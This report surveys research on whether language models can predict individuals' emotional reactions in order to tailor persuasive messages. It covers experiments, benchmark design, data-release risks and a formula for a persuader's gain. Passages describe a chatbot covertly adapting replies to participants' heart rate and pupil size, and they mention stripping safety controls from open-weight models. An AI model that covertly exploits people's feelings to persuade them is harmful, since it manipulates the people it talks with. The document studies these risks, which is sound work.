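How a model uses facts about a person may matter as much as which facts it has. Yazan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 argue against experts' advice about a fictional flood barrier in conversations with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone got the same arguments, but some participants got explanations that opened by mentioning their background and used analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. When the assistant had a neutral tone, these personal analogies made it less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of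 confidence in the experts. A warm tone alone reduced persuasiveness by a similar amount. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. Neither change had a detectable effect on people's final decisions.

The analogies made the answers about 21 words longer but added no information about the flood barrier, so they may have diluted the argument. Choosing different content for different people could work better. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* mentions a study in which personalization alone could do worse than a simple baseline but was highly effective when used to decide how to present statistics.

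The same survey describes a study in which language models playing the part of users predicted that personalized chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behavior. With real participants, personalized chatbots did not change behavior significantly more than chatbots that weren't personalized. A company that tested its tailored messages on digital twins could overestimate their effect in the same way.

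### A chatbot that secretly received heart rate and pupil size

In a November 2026 experiment, *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues came closer to using emotional information by giving a chatbot signals from the person's body instead of a profile. Twenty-four people, recruited through a university, wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which many stronger models have since overtaken. The chatbot argued against an opinion the participant had chosen.

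In two of the conversations, the system sent the model a summary of the signals with each reply. The summary showed how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since the chatbot's last message, and the resting average of each. Participants had one conversation with the signals and one without before they knew about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot could read their signals, and they had another conversation of each kind.

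Before this disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the disclosure, the difference was 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. People may have become warier once they knew, but the disclosure always came halfway through the session, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of time.

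Opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals (53%), compared with 12 of 46 without them (26%). These figures include the conversations after the disclosure, so they don't show the effect of secret sensing alone. With the signals, opinions moved an average of 0.57 points further on a 7-point scale. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the effect could be negligible or substantial.

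When Wei and colleagues gave the model the signals, they also prompted it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other conversations, they left out both the signals and these instructions. The instructions might therefore have made the chatbot more persuasive even if the signals were useless.

A preliminary test separated the two, though it did not measure persuasion. Four researchers judged whether the model's replies adapted to emotion.

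| What the model received | Judgments that the reply adapted to emotion |
|---|---|
| Signals and instructions | 251 of 252 |
| Instructions only | 38 of 252 |
| Signals only | 7 of 252 |
| Neither | 18 of 252 |

The combination clearly changed what the model wrote, but the model can adapt its reply to an emotion the person doesn't have. If it saw that someone's pupils had varied a lot and answered soothingly, the judges would see an adaptation whether that person was anxious, fascinated or just thinking hard. Giving the model another participant's signals with the same instructions would have shown whether the real signals mattered.

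Wei and colleagues never tested whether the model inferred emotions accurately, and they warn against treating the result as evidence that it did. The model labelled the person's state during the conversations, and participants rated their own valence and arousal afterwards, so even a rough comparison of the two would have been informative. Many errors seem likely because pupil size is only a limited guide to how aroused people say they feel, and the headset updated its heart-rate reading just once a second.

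The chatbot's style may explain some of the effect. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't. The prompt limited replies to two sentences, so asking fewer questions left more room for claims, and models in the much larger political experiments persuaded people through claims. The researchers didn't count claims, so this explanation is a guess. The study had 24 participants and used different topics in each condition, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

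### The missing link to emotional prediction

Emotional prediction can help a persuader only if three conditions hold. The model has to predict how the person will react to different messages. The person's reactions have to differ enough from other people's that a different message works best for them. And the reaction the model aims for has to lead to the change the persuader wants. The experiments vary the facts the model receives about the person and measure opinions or behavior at the end, so when tailoring adds nothing, they can't show which condition failed.

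Poor prediction is a likely cause. Models given profiles have been only weakly able to tell people apart, so they have had little basis for choosing different messages for different people. Past reactions to similar messages are usually more useful than profiles, but none of the experiments in this section supplied them. The smoking trial by Sadasivam and colleagues did supply them, but it was too small to show whether the chosen messages helped more people quit.

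A successful persuasion experiment would be just as hard to interpret. A chatbot with access to a person's pulse may persuade because it infers the person's emotions correctly, because it has instructions to vary its tone, or because it asks fewer questions. Participants' impressions don't identify the reason either. After the conversations about Save the Children, people rated the AI above the fundraisers for arousing emotion, but they also rated it higher on all six other qualities in the questionnaire. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

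Most of the experiments may also have left out the situations in which feelings matter most. Researchers paid participants to read the messages or talk with the chatbot, and most of the topics were political. Outside a study, a man with an overdue bill can leave the letter about it unopened, and whether he opens it may depend on how ashamed he feels. In the test on Meta's platforms, people could ignore the advertisements, and tailoring didn't help, but the messages were aimed at broad groups. To test emotional prediction itself, researchers would have to record a model's forecasts of each person's reactions, compare them with what people say they feel, and then randomly send each person either the message forecast to get the best reaction from them or the one forecast to get the best reaction from people in general.

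## What the cases share and how to build a sound benchmark

A model's score means little without the score of a simple rule on the same answers, so the table compares the main prediction studies against such baselines. The smoking row uses results from *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026). The last two rows come from *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), in which four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered survey questions as people with given demographics. The studies use different scores, so each gain can be compared only with the baseline in its own row.

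| What the study predicted | What the model knew | Best simple baseline | Gain over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in valence between diary entries | Past entries and ratings | Latest rating alone: correlation of 0.615 | +0.06 |
| Arousal after news posts (iNews) | Profile and 32 past ratings | None published | Unknown |
| Emotion labels for divisive events (Persona-E²) | Big Five scores | Same model without the scores: 29% correct | −2 points |
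| Likes and dislikes in Serbia | Survey answers | Word-counting classifier: Matthews correlation of 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Ratings of anti-smoking messages for content | Profile and seven past ratings | Smoker's own average: 42% correct (estimate) | About +7 points |
| Repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 | Long profile | Other people's average answer: 75.6% accuracy | −2.9 points |
| New studies with the same people | Long profile | Other people's average answer: 76.9% accuracy | −1.1 points |
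| Social attitudes in the United States | Demographics | Programs trained on real people's demographics and answers | Below zero |
| Values in 63 countries | Demographics | The same kind of program | −11 to −22 points |

Most researchers don't make this comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models as stand-ins for people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer would have done.

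Across the studies, a description of a person adds little to what averages predict. Past ratings of similar material help more, but much of the gain comes from the person effect. None of the studies compared a language model with a baseline that adds the message average to the person's average. The Serbian classifier comes closest to such a baseline, and it beat GPT-5.2.

Results differ partly because studies use different baselines. Han, Devkota and colleagues report that their digital twins beat conventional classifiers by 13 percentage points on average. But they could have built a stronger baseline from each smoker's earlier ratings and about 16 other smokers' ratings of each test message.

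The strength of a baseline also depends on which feeling is being predicted. In iNews, readers' agreement was 0.468 for valence but only 0.145 for arousal, so other readers' ratings are a much stronger baseline for valence. Studies also differ in how closely the facts known about a person relate to the test questions, which helps explain why the German twins ranked people so much better than the American ones.

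### A good score without knowing what anyone prefers

Suppose two people rate four messages from 1 to 7.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Person B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

A predictor that always predicts 6 for A and 2 for B gets four ratings exactly right and misses the other four by one point, for a mean absolute error of 0.5. The squared distances of the eight ratings from their overall mean of 4 add up to 36, and the difference between the two people accounts for 32 of that. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings is therefore √(32 ÷ 36) = 0.94. But because the predictor gives each person the same rating for every message, it can't identify which message either person would prefer, and it misses that message 4 is A's favorite and B's least favorite.

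The message averages seem to do better only because each one includes the rating it is supposed to predict. They correlate at 0.5 with each person's ratings, but using only B's ratings to predict A's gives a correlation of −0.5. A benchmark should therefore calculate message averages from other people's ratings only, as Ahn and colleagues did. The problem is smaller with more raters, but in iNews a reader's own rating still makes up about a fifth of each post's average.

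### Many people, the same messages

To separate the message effect from the person-by-message effect, researchers need many people to rate the same messages. In iNews, differences between posts account for 13.1% of the variance in arousal, so the average rating from four other readers captures only 38% of the true differences between posts. With 200 posts instead of 2,899, the 15,000 ratings in iNews would have provided 75 readers per post, and the average rating from the other 74 readers would capture 92%.

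*PHORECAST* (2025) goes further in this direction, with more than 30,000 responses by over 1,000 people to 37 public health posters, or about 800 per poster. The responses include emotional reactions and intentions, and the dataset also has demographic and psychological data on each person. This is enough to measure the average response to each poster very precisely. But 37 posters on seven topics are few for testing whether a model can handle new messages, so a benchmark with a few hundred messages would be a better compromise.

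Researchers should also measure feelings in more than one way. In *Robust to Which Measure?* (2026), a post on Research Communities by Springer Nature, Ryan Sangbaek Kim describes testing whether more complex stories about relationships contain stronger emotion. Across 351,734 stories, the correlation between complexity and emotional strength was −0.061 when positive and negative sentences could cancel out, and 0.186 or 0.220 with measures that prevented this. Kim measured the emotion in texts, but a single valence rating has the same weakness. A reader who is both proud and sad about a daughter leaving home may choose the middle of the scale, just as a reader who feels nothing would. Separate ratings of several emotions would distinguish the two readers.

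### Repeat ratings and the ceiling

Even a perfect model can't predict noise. Suppose a rating is the sum of a person's true reaction and unrelated noise, and the true reaction accounts for 64% of the variance. This share is the reliability. If the true reaction stays the same and the noise is new each time, it is also the correlation to expect between two ratings of the same messages. The highest possible correlation between predictions and a single set of ratings is its square root:

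ceiling = √0.64 = 0.8

A model that scores 0.6 has then reached three quarters of the possible correlation.

Reliability has to be measured on the same differences as the score. Suppose A rates the four messages again and gives 5, 7, 6 and 6, while B gives 3, 2, 1 and 2. The two sets of eight ratings correlate at 0.89, although each person's first and second ratings are uncorrelated. The correlation is high only because A rates higher than B. For a within-person score, researchers need the within-person reliability, which here is zero.

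According to Ahn and colleagues, stable differences make up 61.2% of the variance left in Twin-2K-500 after removing each question's average. The twins explained 5.3% of that variance, or about 9% of the most they could have explained.

Han, Devkota and colleagues had no repeat ratings. They suggested that noise explains many of the twins' errors, citing earlier research in which people's consistency was about 81%. But that figure comes from surveys on other subjects, so it is weak evidence about noise in ratings of anti-smoking messages. They recommended collecting repeat ratings in future.

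Researchers could retest people's reactions to emotional messages a few weeks later, mixing a sample of the old messages with new ones. About 300 pairs of first and repeat responses would be enough to estimate a reliability of 0.64 to within roughly 0.07, if the pairs were independent. A surprising headline will have less effect the second time, so researchers could also use two different messages about similar events. Both methods give only an approximate ceiling on a model's accuracy, because a model with data on a reader's poor sleep could predict part of what researchers would count as noise.

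### New people and new messages

A model can do well on familiar people or messages but predict nothing about new ones. Ahn and colleagues found that one version of Kolluri and colleagues' model explained 7.6% of people's departures from the average answers in the studies it was trained on, but only 0.7% in studies left out of training.

A benchmark should therefore report four results, since both the person and the message can be familiar or new. Each needs its own baseline.

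| | Others have rated the message | Nobody has rated the message |
|---|---|---|
| The person has past ratings | Message average plus the person's usual distance from it | Model's prediction for a typical reader plus the person's usual distance from the average |
| The person has only a profile | Message average adjusted for demographics | Model's prediction for a typical reader adjusted for demographics |

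Researchers disagree about whether a message average is a fair baseline. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) left out a similar baseline, the most common answer to each question, because calculating it requires the answers the model is meant to predict. Ahn and colleagues reply that a benchmark already contains those answers, and that comparing them with the model's predictions shows whether the model can tell people apart. Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different uses. The message average is a fair baseline for an app that reuses old messages, but predictions about a new letter are more fairly compared with the model's own prediction for a typical reader.

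That prediction can be hard to improve on. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used records from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same story on its visitors. GPT-4.1 picked the headline with the highest click rate 61.7% of the time when it answered as a generic reader, but 42.0% of the time when it averaged the answers of ten personas, or invented people. The test measured how crowds responded and used only sets of headlines with a clear winner, but it shows that adding personas can make a model's predictions worse.

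Human judges should make the same predictions as the model from the same information, and some of them should also know the person. The closest test so far is *Can you out-predict the AI?*, an online game based on the Serbian study. Each player predicts reactions to only ten posts, and the game compares the guesses with how people of a similar profile reacted. A player who is right 67% of the time on average could easily score anywhere from four to nine out of ten. Hundreds of judges, each predicting the ratings of one real person, would give a useful average.

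### Checking that the model hasn't seen the answers

Models learn from much of the public internet, so they may have seen a published dataset. Hu and Collier announced iNews in early 2025 and planned to put it on a public website. Shi and colleagues later used the same ratings to test newer models. Those models did only modestly better, which suggests they had not memorized the answers but doesn't rule out some exposure.

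The safest solution is to collect ratings after the model's training data ends and keep them private until testing is over. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* also separates answers by date, using those from before 2023 to predict later ones by the same people. This prevents the model from using a later answer to infer an earlier one, but it protects against memorization only if the model's training ended before the later answers became public.

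Answers can also leak through the prompt. Ahn and colleagues checked that none of the 2,058 profiles in Twin-2K-500 contained the person's earlier answers to the test questions. A benchmark of messages needs a similar check for near-duplicates, because a person's rating of one version of a headline nearly reveals their rating of another.

### The main score

The main score should be the average within-person correlation between predicted and actual ratings, reported beside the score from predicting each message's average rating for everyone. This correlation measures how well the model predicts which messages each person prefers, regardless of how generously that person rates overall. With 20 test messages, one person's correlation would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.23, but averaging over 300 people would reduce that to about 0.013.

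A second score should measure the person-by-message effect directly, by correlating predictions and ratings after removing the person and message averages. In the example, A rates message 4 one point higher than the two averages imply, and B rates it one point lower. To predict these differences, a model needs information beyond the two averages.

The rules for ties can change the result. A predictor that gives all of A's messages the same rating has no within-person correlation, because the formula divides by zero. In Maiorano's test of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the generic reader gave all the headlines the same score in 51 of 188 sets, and the main comparison of correlations left those sets out. The generic reader led by 0.22 in the sets where both methods had a correlation. If every undefined correlation counts as zero, its lead across all 188 sets is about 0.16. Counting them as zero is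 better for a benchmark, because a model that can't choose between messages shouldn't benefit from having those sets excluded.

Correlation doesn't show whether predictions are the right size, so a benchmark also has to test calibration. When a model predicts that one message will please someone two points more than another, the actual difference should average two points. When models give probabilities, researchers can use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If someone likes 70% of a certain kind of post, predicting 70% each time gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Predicting 100% gives a worse score, 0.30, so a forecaster does better by stating its real uncertainty. Chen and colleagues used scores of this kind, and the language models still did worse than the baseline.

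Researchers should also report results for different groups of people. Chen and colleagues found that political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Using the models to choose which group to target would have led to the wrong choice in 50% to 72% of cases. Separating results only by age or politics could miss part of this problem, because a model that relies on stereotypes does well on typical members of a group. A benchmark should therefore also separate people who usually react as most others do from those who don't.

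### How much to tell the model

Testing a model with only one amount of personal data can be misleading. When Hu and Collier gave Gemini 1.5 Pro four of a reader's past ratings, it predicted less well than with none. With posts shown as text, its predictions recovered once it had 8 ratings, or 16 if it also had the reader's profile. Researchers who stopped at four would have concluded that past ratings don't help. At 32 ratings, adding the profile still raised exact accuracy from 42.1% to 44.4%.

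A benchmark should test a model first with no personal data, then with demographics, a full profile and increasing numbers of past ratings, each alone and in combination. In the new studies with the Twin-2K-500 participants, Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of people's departures from the average with an empty profile, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full profile.

Two controls would show what a model learns from a person's data. In the first, researchers shuffle the person's past ratings among the messages they rated. The shuffled ratings still show how the person uses the scale, but no longer which messages they liked, so any drop in the model's score reflects what it had learned about their taste. In the second, researchers give the model somebody else's data to test whether the improvement comes from information about this person or just from a longer prompt.

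### Getting the model's best performance

A low score may mean that the researchers used a poor prompt, in which case a company or fraudster with more time could do better. Researchers should try different prompts, examples, step-by-step reasoning, further training and the strongest models available. They should choose the best method using data from a separate group of people before using the test answers. Han, Devkota and colleagues compared seven prompting methods on five models and highlighted the best results on the test messages, which probably makes those methods look slightly better than they would on new messages.

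When a language model predicts poorly, a conventional program can help show whether the profiles lack useful information or the model fails to use it. Ahn and colleagues trained such a program on the Twin-2K-500 profiles and other people's answers to the test questions. It explained 15.4% of people's departures from the average, compared with 5.3% for the language model. Changing the prompt, settings or language model gave results between 3.9% and 6.2%. The profiles therefore contained much more useful information than the language model used. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since only the program had other people's answers. Giving the language model a sample of those answers would test whether it could use them.

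Benchmarks should count refusals separately because their meaning depends on the purpose of the test. A refusal is a failure for a user who wants a prediction, but a risk assessment has to consider that the model may still make the prediction if prompted differently. Hu and Collier recorded a prediction of −1 when a model gave no usable answer, which happened rarely.

### Replacing people with simulated ones

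Some benchmarks have a language model play the recipient, which avoids the cost of recruiting people. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could influence simulated people in 500 debates, 90 counseling conversations and 100 everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 played every recipient from a written profile and also scored the conversations from 1 to 9. GPT-5.1 had the highest average score for its effect on recipients, at 5.79.

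Giving the persuader the recipient's profile raised that score by 18% on average across the ten models. Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller gain of about 5% with real people, although the scales differ. The simulated recipient was told to act according to the profile, so the persuader could see the instructions the recipient was following. Real people don't follow a profile, and even an accurate one leaves out most of what determines their reactions.

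The researchers did check their simulation against people. For the debates, they used conversations from a Reddit forum where users mark replies that changed their minds. They removed each user's final message, had the simulated user write a new one, and had the judge score the result. When they paired a random conversation that had changed the user's mind with one that had not, the first got the higher score 67% of the time if the simulated user had a profile and 60.5% if it did not. Guessing would give 50%. When the judge could read the real user's messages, the figure was 96%. The judge was therefore good at recognizing a changed mind, but the simulated users were poor at predicting whose mind would change.

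In another check, five people had a total of 50 conversations with a persuader, and simulated versions of them discussed the same topics with it. The same DeepSeek model scored both sets of conversations for persuasion, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.45. Even if the 50 conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.65. Some of the correlation may also come from the topics, because some opinions may be easier to change in both people and simulations. And because the model judged both versions, the check doesn't show whether the five people felt persuaded.

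Ψ-Bench pairs each topic with a single profile, so it can't show whether different people need different arguments on the same topic. The researchers suggest testing several profiles per topic. They also trained a small model to guess the recipient's profile from the conversation, which improved persuasion. But its guesses about debaters were only slightly closer to the true profile than a deliberately wrong profile was (about 52% similarity, compared with 47%). The small model may have picked up the few details that mattered, or the simulated recipients may respond to cues that wouldn't persuade a real person.

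In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built social networks in which language models wrote and commented on posts while playing different personas. In networks with four models, the model behind an account explained 31.7% of the variance in comments per post, while its persona explained 5.6%. A persuader could similarly do well on Ψ-Bench because DeepSeek responds to its writing style, regardless of which persona DeepSeek is playing.

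Simulated recipients are still useful for finding faults in a test before people take part, or for trying messages too harmful to send to anyone. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) recommends checking simulations against what specific users did instead of asking whether the simulated replies seem plausible. For a persuasion benchmark, this would mean testing several persuaders on both real and simulated recipients and checking whether the persuaders rank in the same order with both groups.

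### Consent and release

A good benchmark records how identifiable kinds of people, and perhaps identifiable individuals, react to particular messages, which is information a manipulator would want. For iNews, Hu and Collier obtained informed consent, paid participants and planned to replace their recruitment-site identities with new numbers. But removing names may not be enough when a dataset contains dozens of facts about each person. The 291 readers came from 97 postcode areas, an average of three per area. If a release included those areas, a neighbor who knew that someone had taken part could often find that person's answers from their age and gender.

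Participants should consent to each use of their data separately. Someone may agree to let researchers test predictions of their feelings but not to let a company train a model on their answers. They should be able to refuse the training and still take part, and to withdraw their data before it is released. Withdrawing after a public release has little effect because others have already copied the data.

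Social media records can be much more detailed than surveys. *PsyMemBehav* (2026) describes a dataset of 5.57 million actions by 5,862 real users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, or about 950 per person. The paper also presents a 27-billion-parameter system, small enough to run outside a major AI company, that scored 59.7 for the quality of its imitated replies, compared with 54.3 for GPT-5.4. The benchmark covers only posts that users reacted to, so it doesn't test whether a model can predict when someone will ignore a post.

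It is uncertain how much a published dataset would help a manipulator. In the tests by Ahn and colleagues, training on people's answers brought little or no benefit on new studies, which suggests that the risk from similar datasets has so far been modest. Large platforms also have far more data about their users than any published benchmark contains, but a release could help smaller groups that lack such data, including fraudsters. Han, Du and colleagues argue that a higher score on Ψ-Bench is unlikely to carry over to harmful persuasion because models have safety controls. But their profile-guessing model, trained only on debates, also improved persuasion in counseling and everyday requests, at least with simulated recipients. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safety controls.

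Researchers could reduce the risk by publishing the messages and a small practice set, while keeping the test participants' profiles and ratings on a secure server. Other teams would submit a system to run there and receive only its scores. This would also keep the answers out of future training data. Outsiders couldn't check the hidden data for errors, however, so independent researchers should be able to inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. The organizers should also keep every prediction because, as Bickley points out, companies can change or retire a model without notice, which may make its results impossible to reproduce.

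## How accurate a prediction must be to help a persuader

How many more people a persuader could win over by using predicted reactions depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with actual reactions, how differently people respond to the same messages, and how many messages the persuader can choose from. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore not enough on its own to calculate the gain. In the simplest case, a short formula combines all three factors.

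### Choosing the best-looking message

Suppose a debt charity has k letters that are equally persuasive on average, and a model picks one for each recipient. Compared with sending everyone the same letter, the average gain in persuasion is:

gain = ρ × σ × E(k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the person-by-message effects on persuasion. Each effect is how much further a letter moves one person than we would expect from the letter's average effect and that person's general persuadability. ρ is the within-person correlation between the predicted and true values of these effects. E(k) is the average of the highest of k random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

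Out of five letters, the letter with the highest prediction is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean prediction. Because predictions are imperfect, a letter predicted to be one standard deviation better than average is on average only ρ standard deviations better, and each standard deviation is worth σ points. Choosing the letter with the highest prediction therefore gains an average of 1.16ρσ points over an average letter.

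The table gives the gain when σ is 2 points on a 100-point opinion scale. The values of σ and ρ are illustrative.

| ρ | 2 messages | 5 messages | 10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 1 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points | 3.1 points |
| ρ needed for a one-point gain | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Writing more messages can make up for weak predictions, though slowly. With a hundred messages, E(k) is 2.51, and a ρ of 0.2 is enough for a one-point gain. A language model can write a hundred letters in minutes, but they have to differ in ways that matter to the reader. Each person would react almost identically to a hundred rewordings of one letter, so σ would be close to zero.

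The formula assumes that effects and predictions follow bell curves, that each letter's effect on a person is unrelated to the other letters' effects, and that the model is equally accurate for everyone. It also assumes that everybody reads the letter.

The assumption that the letters are equally good on average matters most. If one letter is better, a persuader without a model can send it to everybody, and the model helps only by finding the exceptions. Suppose there are two letters, and letter A is d points better than letter B on average. The gain over always sending A is:

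gain = s × φ(d ÷ s) − d × Φ(−d ÷ s), where s = ρ × σ × √2

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With σ at 2 and ρ at 0.5, the gain is 0.56 points if the letters are equally good. It falls to 0.20 if A is one point better and to 0.05 if A is two points better. A model that predicts individual reactions moderately well is therefore almost useless to a persuader who already has one clearly superior message.

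### From feeling to persuasion

A model that predicts feelings has to clear a further hurdle, because the feeling must be related to the change the persuader wants. Let a be the model's emotional accuracy, meaning the within-person correlation between predicted and actual feelings once the message averages are removed. Let b be the correlation between those feelings and the persuasive effect. If the model's predictions are related to persuasion only through the feeling, then:

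ρ = a × b

With an accuracy of 0.2 and a link of 0.3, ρ is only 0.06. The gain with five messages is then 0.06 × 2 × 1.16 = 0.14 points, less than a third of the half point that a ρ of 0.2 would give. Perfect emotional accuracy would raise ρ to 0.3 and the gain to only 0.7 points. With these inputs, a persuader who predicts only feelings would need 13 messages to gain a full point, even with perfect predictions.

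The link of 0.3 is also illustrative, and the real one may be weaker. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots asked for charitable donations using different emotional language or expressing different personalities. The variations changed people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change how much they donated.

The same emotion may also affect people in opposite ways. For example, fear may push one smoker to quit and another to stop reading. If the correlation between fear and persuasion were 0.3 for half of the readers and −0.3 for the other half, a persuader who always chose the most frightening message would gain nothing on average, however well the model predicted fear.

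On the other hand, multiplying the two correlations may understate what a good model can do. A model that can identify why a bill makes someone ashamed may also be able to infer that person's beliefs about debt, and could use those beliefs to choose an argument without any reference to shame. In that case, ρ would be higher than a × b.

A British experiment on climate messages came close to testing the link between accurate prediction and persuasion (Sorace, Robinson and colleagues, 2025, *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*). The researchers first had people choose between pairs of messages that varied in emotional tone, in the benefit they stressed (security or jobs) and in the policies they proposed. They used these choices to train a program that predicted which message each person in a new sample would like. They also combined the most popular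 components into one message for everybody.

The message for everybody raised support for net-zero policies from 42% to 52%. The personally chosen messages did better only among people who already favored climate action. Support also fell more among people who saw messages they were predicted to dislike than it rose among people who saw messages they were predicted to like. According to the formula, choosing the worst message for each person should lower support as much as choosing the best one raises it. If the imbalance holds elsewhere, someone who wants to put people off a cause could succeed with less accurate predictions than someone who wants to win them over. But the experiment doesn't give a value for b, because preferring a message isn't the same as having a feeling about it.

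### Why published correlations are not ρ

Correlations from earlier studies, such as the digital twins' 0.197 on new questions, are not reliable substitutes for ρ in the formula because they can be much higher. Across-person correlations can include the person effect, and within-person correlations include the message effect. Neither effect helps a model choose different messages for different people.

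Noise in people's answers makes predictions look less accurate than they are. If the answers have a reliability of 0.64, an observed correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 ÷ √0.64 = 0.25 with people's true reactions.

Most published results, including the top-K test on anti-smoking messages, also concern ratings, answers or likes instead of changes in opinion.

A message's persuasive effect on one person is harder to study than a rating because nobody can observe the effect. Suppose a man's support for a policy rises from 50 to 58 after he reads a letter. To know the letter's effect, researchers would need to know what he would have answered at the same moment if he hadn't read it. His support might have risen three points anyway, after he reconsidered the question or saw the news. Showing him a second letter later doesn't solve the problem, because he has already read the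 first.

If a message affects people differently, opinions should vary more among those who read it than among those who don't. Experiments could in principle use this difference to estimate σ, but it is tiny. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the message's effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and are unrelated to people's starting opinions, the standard deviation among readers is √(25² + 2²) = 25.08 points. Researchers would need almost 400,000 people in each group for that 0.08-point difference to be twice its standard error.

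Researchers can measure the gain with fewer people by randomly sending each person either the model's pick or the message that works best on average. This gives the product of ρ, σ and E(k), but not their separate values. With the same spread of opinions, the experiment would still need about 39,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions reduces that number, but a typical experiment is still far too small.

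This helps explain the null results for tailored messages. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about two points or more, while the gain from a ρ of 0.2 and five messages would be half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 0.43 points among nearly 77,000 people, which is about what weak prediction would produce if σ were 2. A higher σ with even weaker predictions would give the same gain, so the result isn't evidence for these particular values.

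### How much people differ in what persuades them

Advertising experiments give a rough idea of σ. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, the researchers randomly assigned people in a national sample to watch either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they planned to vote.

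The researchers made 59 experimental comparisons and estimated how much the true effects varied between them, after allowing for chance differences between samples. They then did the same for subgroups of voters, divided by party and by whether they lived in a closely contested state.

| Outcome | Average effect | Standard deviation between experiments | Standard deviation between subgroup results |
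|---|---|---|---|
| Favorability (1 to 5) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Vote intention (percentage points) | 0.7 | 2 | 2 |

The first standard deviation mainly reflects differences between advertisements, which a campaign can exploit without knowing anything about individuals. The second combines those differences with differences between groups of voters, so neither is σ. Removing the first from the second leaves √(0.15² − 0.07²) = 0.13 points for favorability, or about 3% of the length of the scale, and about zero for vote intention. A σ of 2 points out of 100 is between these two results, but both are based on averages for large groups, and individuals within a group may differ much more.

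Coppock and colleagues conclude that advertisements' effects don't vary greatly from person to person. This is reasonable for the groups they compared, but they didn't measure personality or moral values. Their tests for variation were also less clear-cut than the article suggested. The article gave a p-value of 0.96 for differences in vote intention between subgroups, which would mean the results varied no more than chance would predict. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects this to 0.0961 and also corrects seven other numbers. The new p-value is still above the usual threshold of 0.05, and none of the corrections changes a conclusion. For favorability, the same test showed significant differences (P = 0.0002).

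For a persuader, σ covers only messages that serve the same goal. This excludes one of those differences, even though it looks like matching. Among Democrats, advertisements for the Democratic side moved favorability by 0.11 points in the intended direction, and those for the Republican side by −0.03. A Republican campaign can't use this difference, because the advertisements that work better on Democrats support its opponent.

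In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues compared messages with the same goal. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes their two-phase design. In the first phase, more than 23,000 Americans watched one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or universal basic income, or read only basic information. The researchers used the results to train a program to predict which advertisement would work best for which kind of person.

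In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 new participants to receive only the basic information, a random advertisement, the advertisement that had done best overall, or the one the program picked for them. The program used one to four facts about each person.

Picking advertisements using one fact about each person, such as their political party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using more facts added nothing. The advantage varied between policies. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, targeted advertisements on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single one. In a second experiment, the program also chose which issue to raise with each person. This worked better than using untested advertisements, but no better than showing everyone one well-tested advertisement.

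These results suggest that σ isn't negligible for some policies. If the best advertisement raised support by a hypothetical 3 points, a 70% advantage would be 2.1 points. With five equally good advertisements, by the formula, ρ × σ would have to be 2.1 ÷ 1.16 = 1.8 points. Since ρ can't be more than 1, σ would have to be at least 1.8 points, and larger if the program's predictions were imperfect or one advertisement was better than the others on average.

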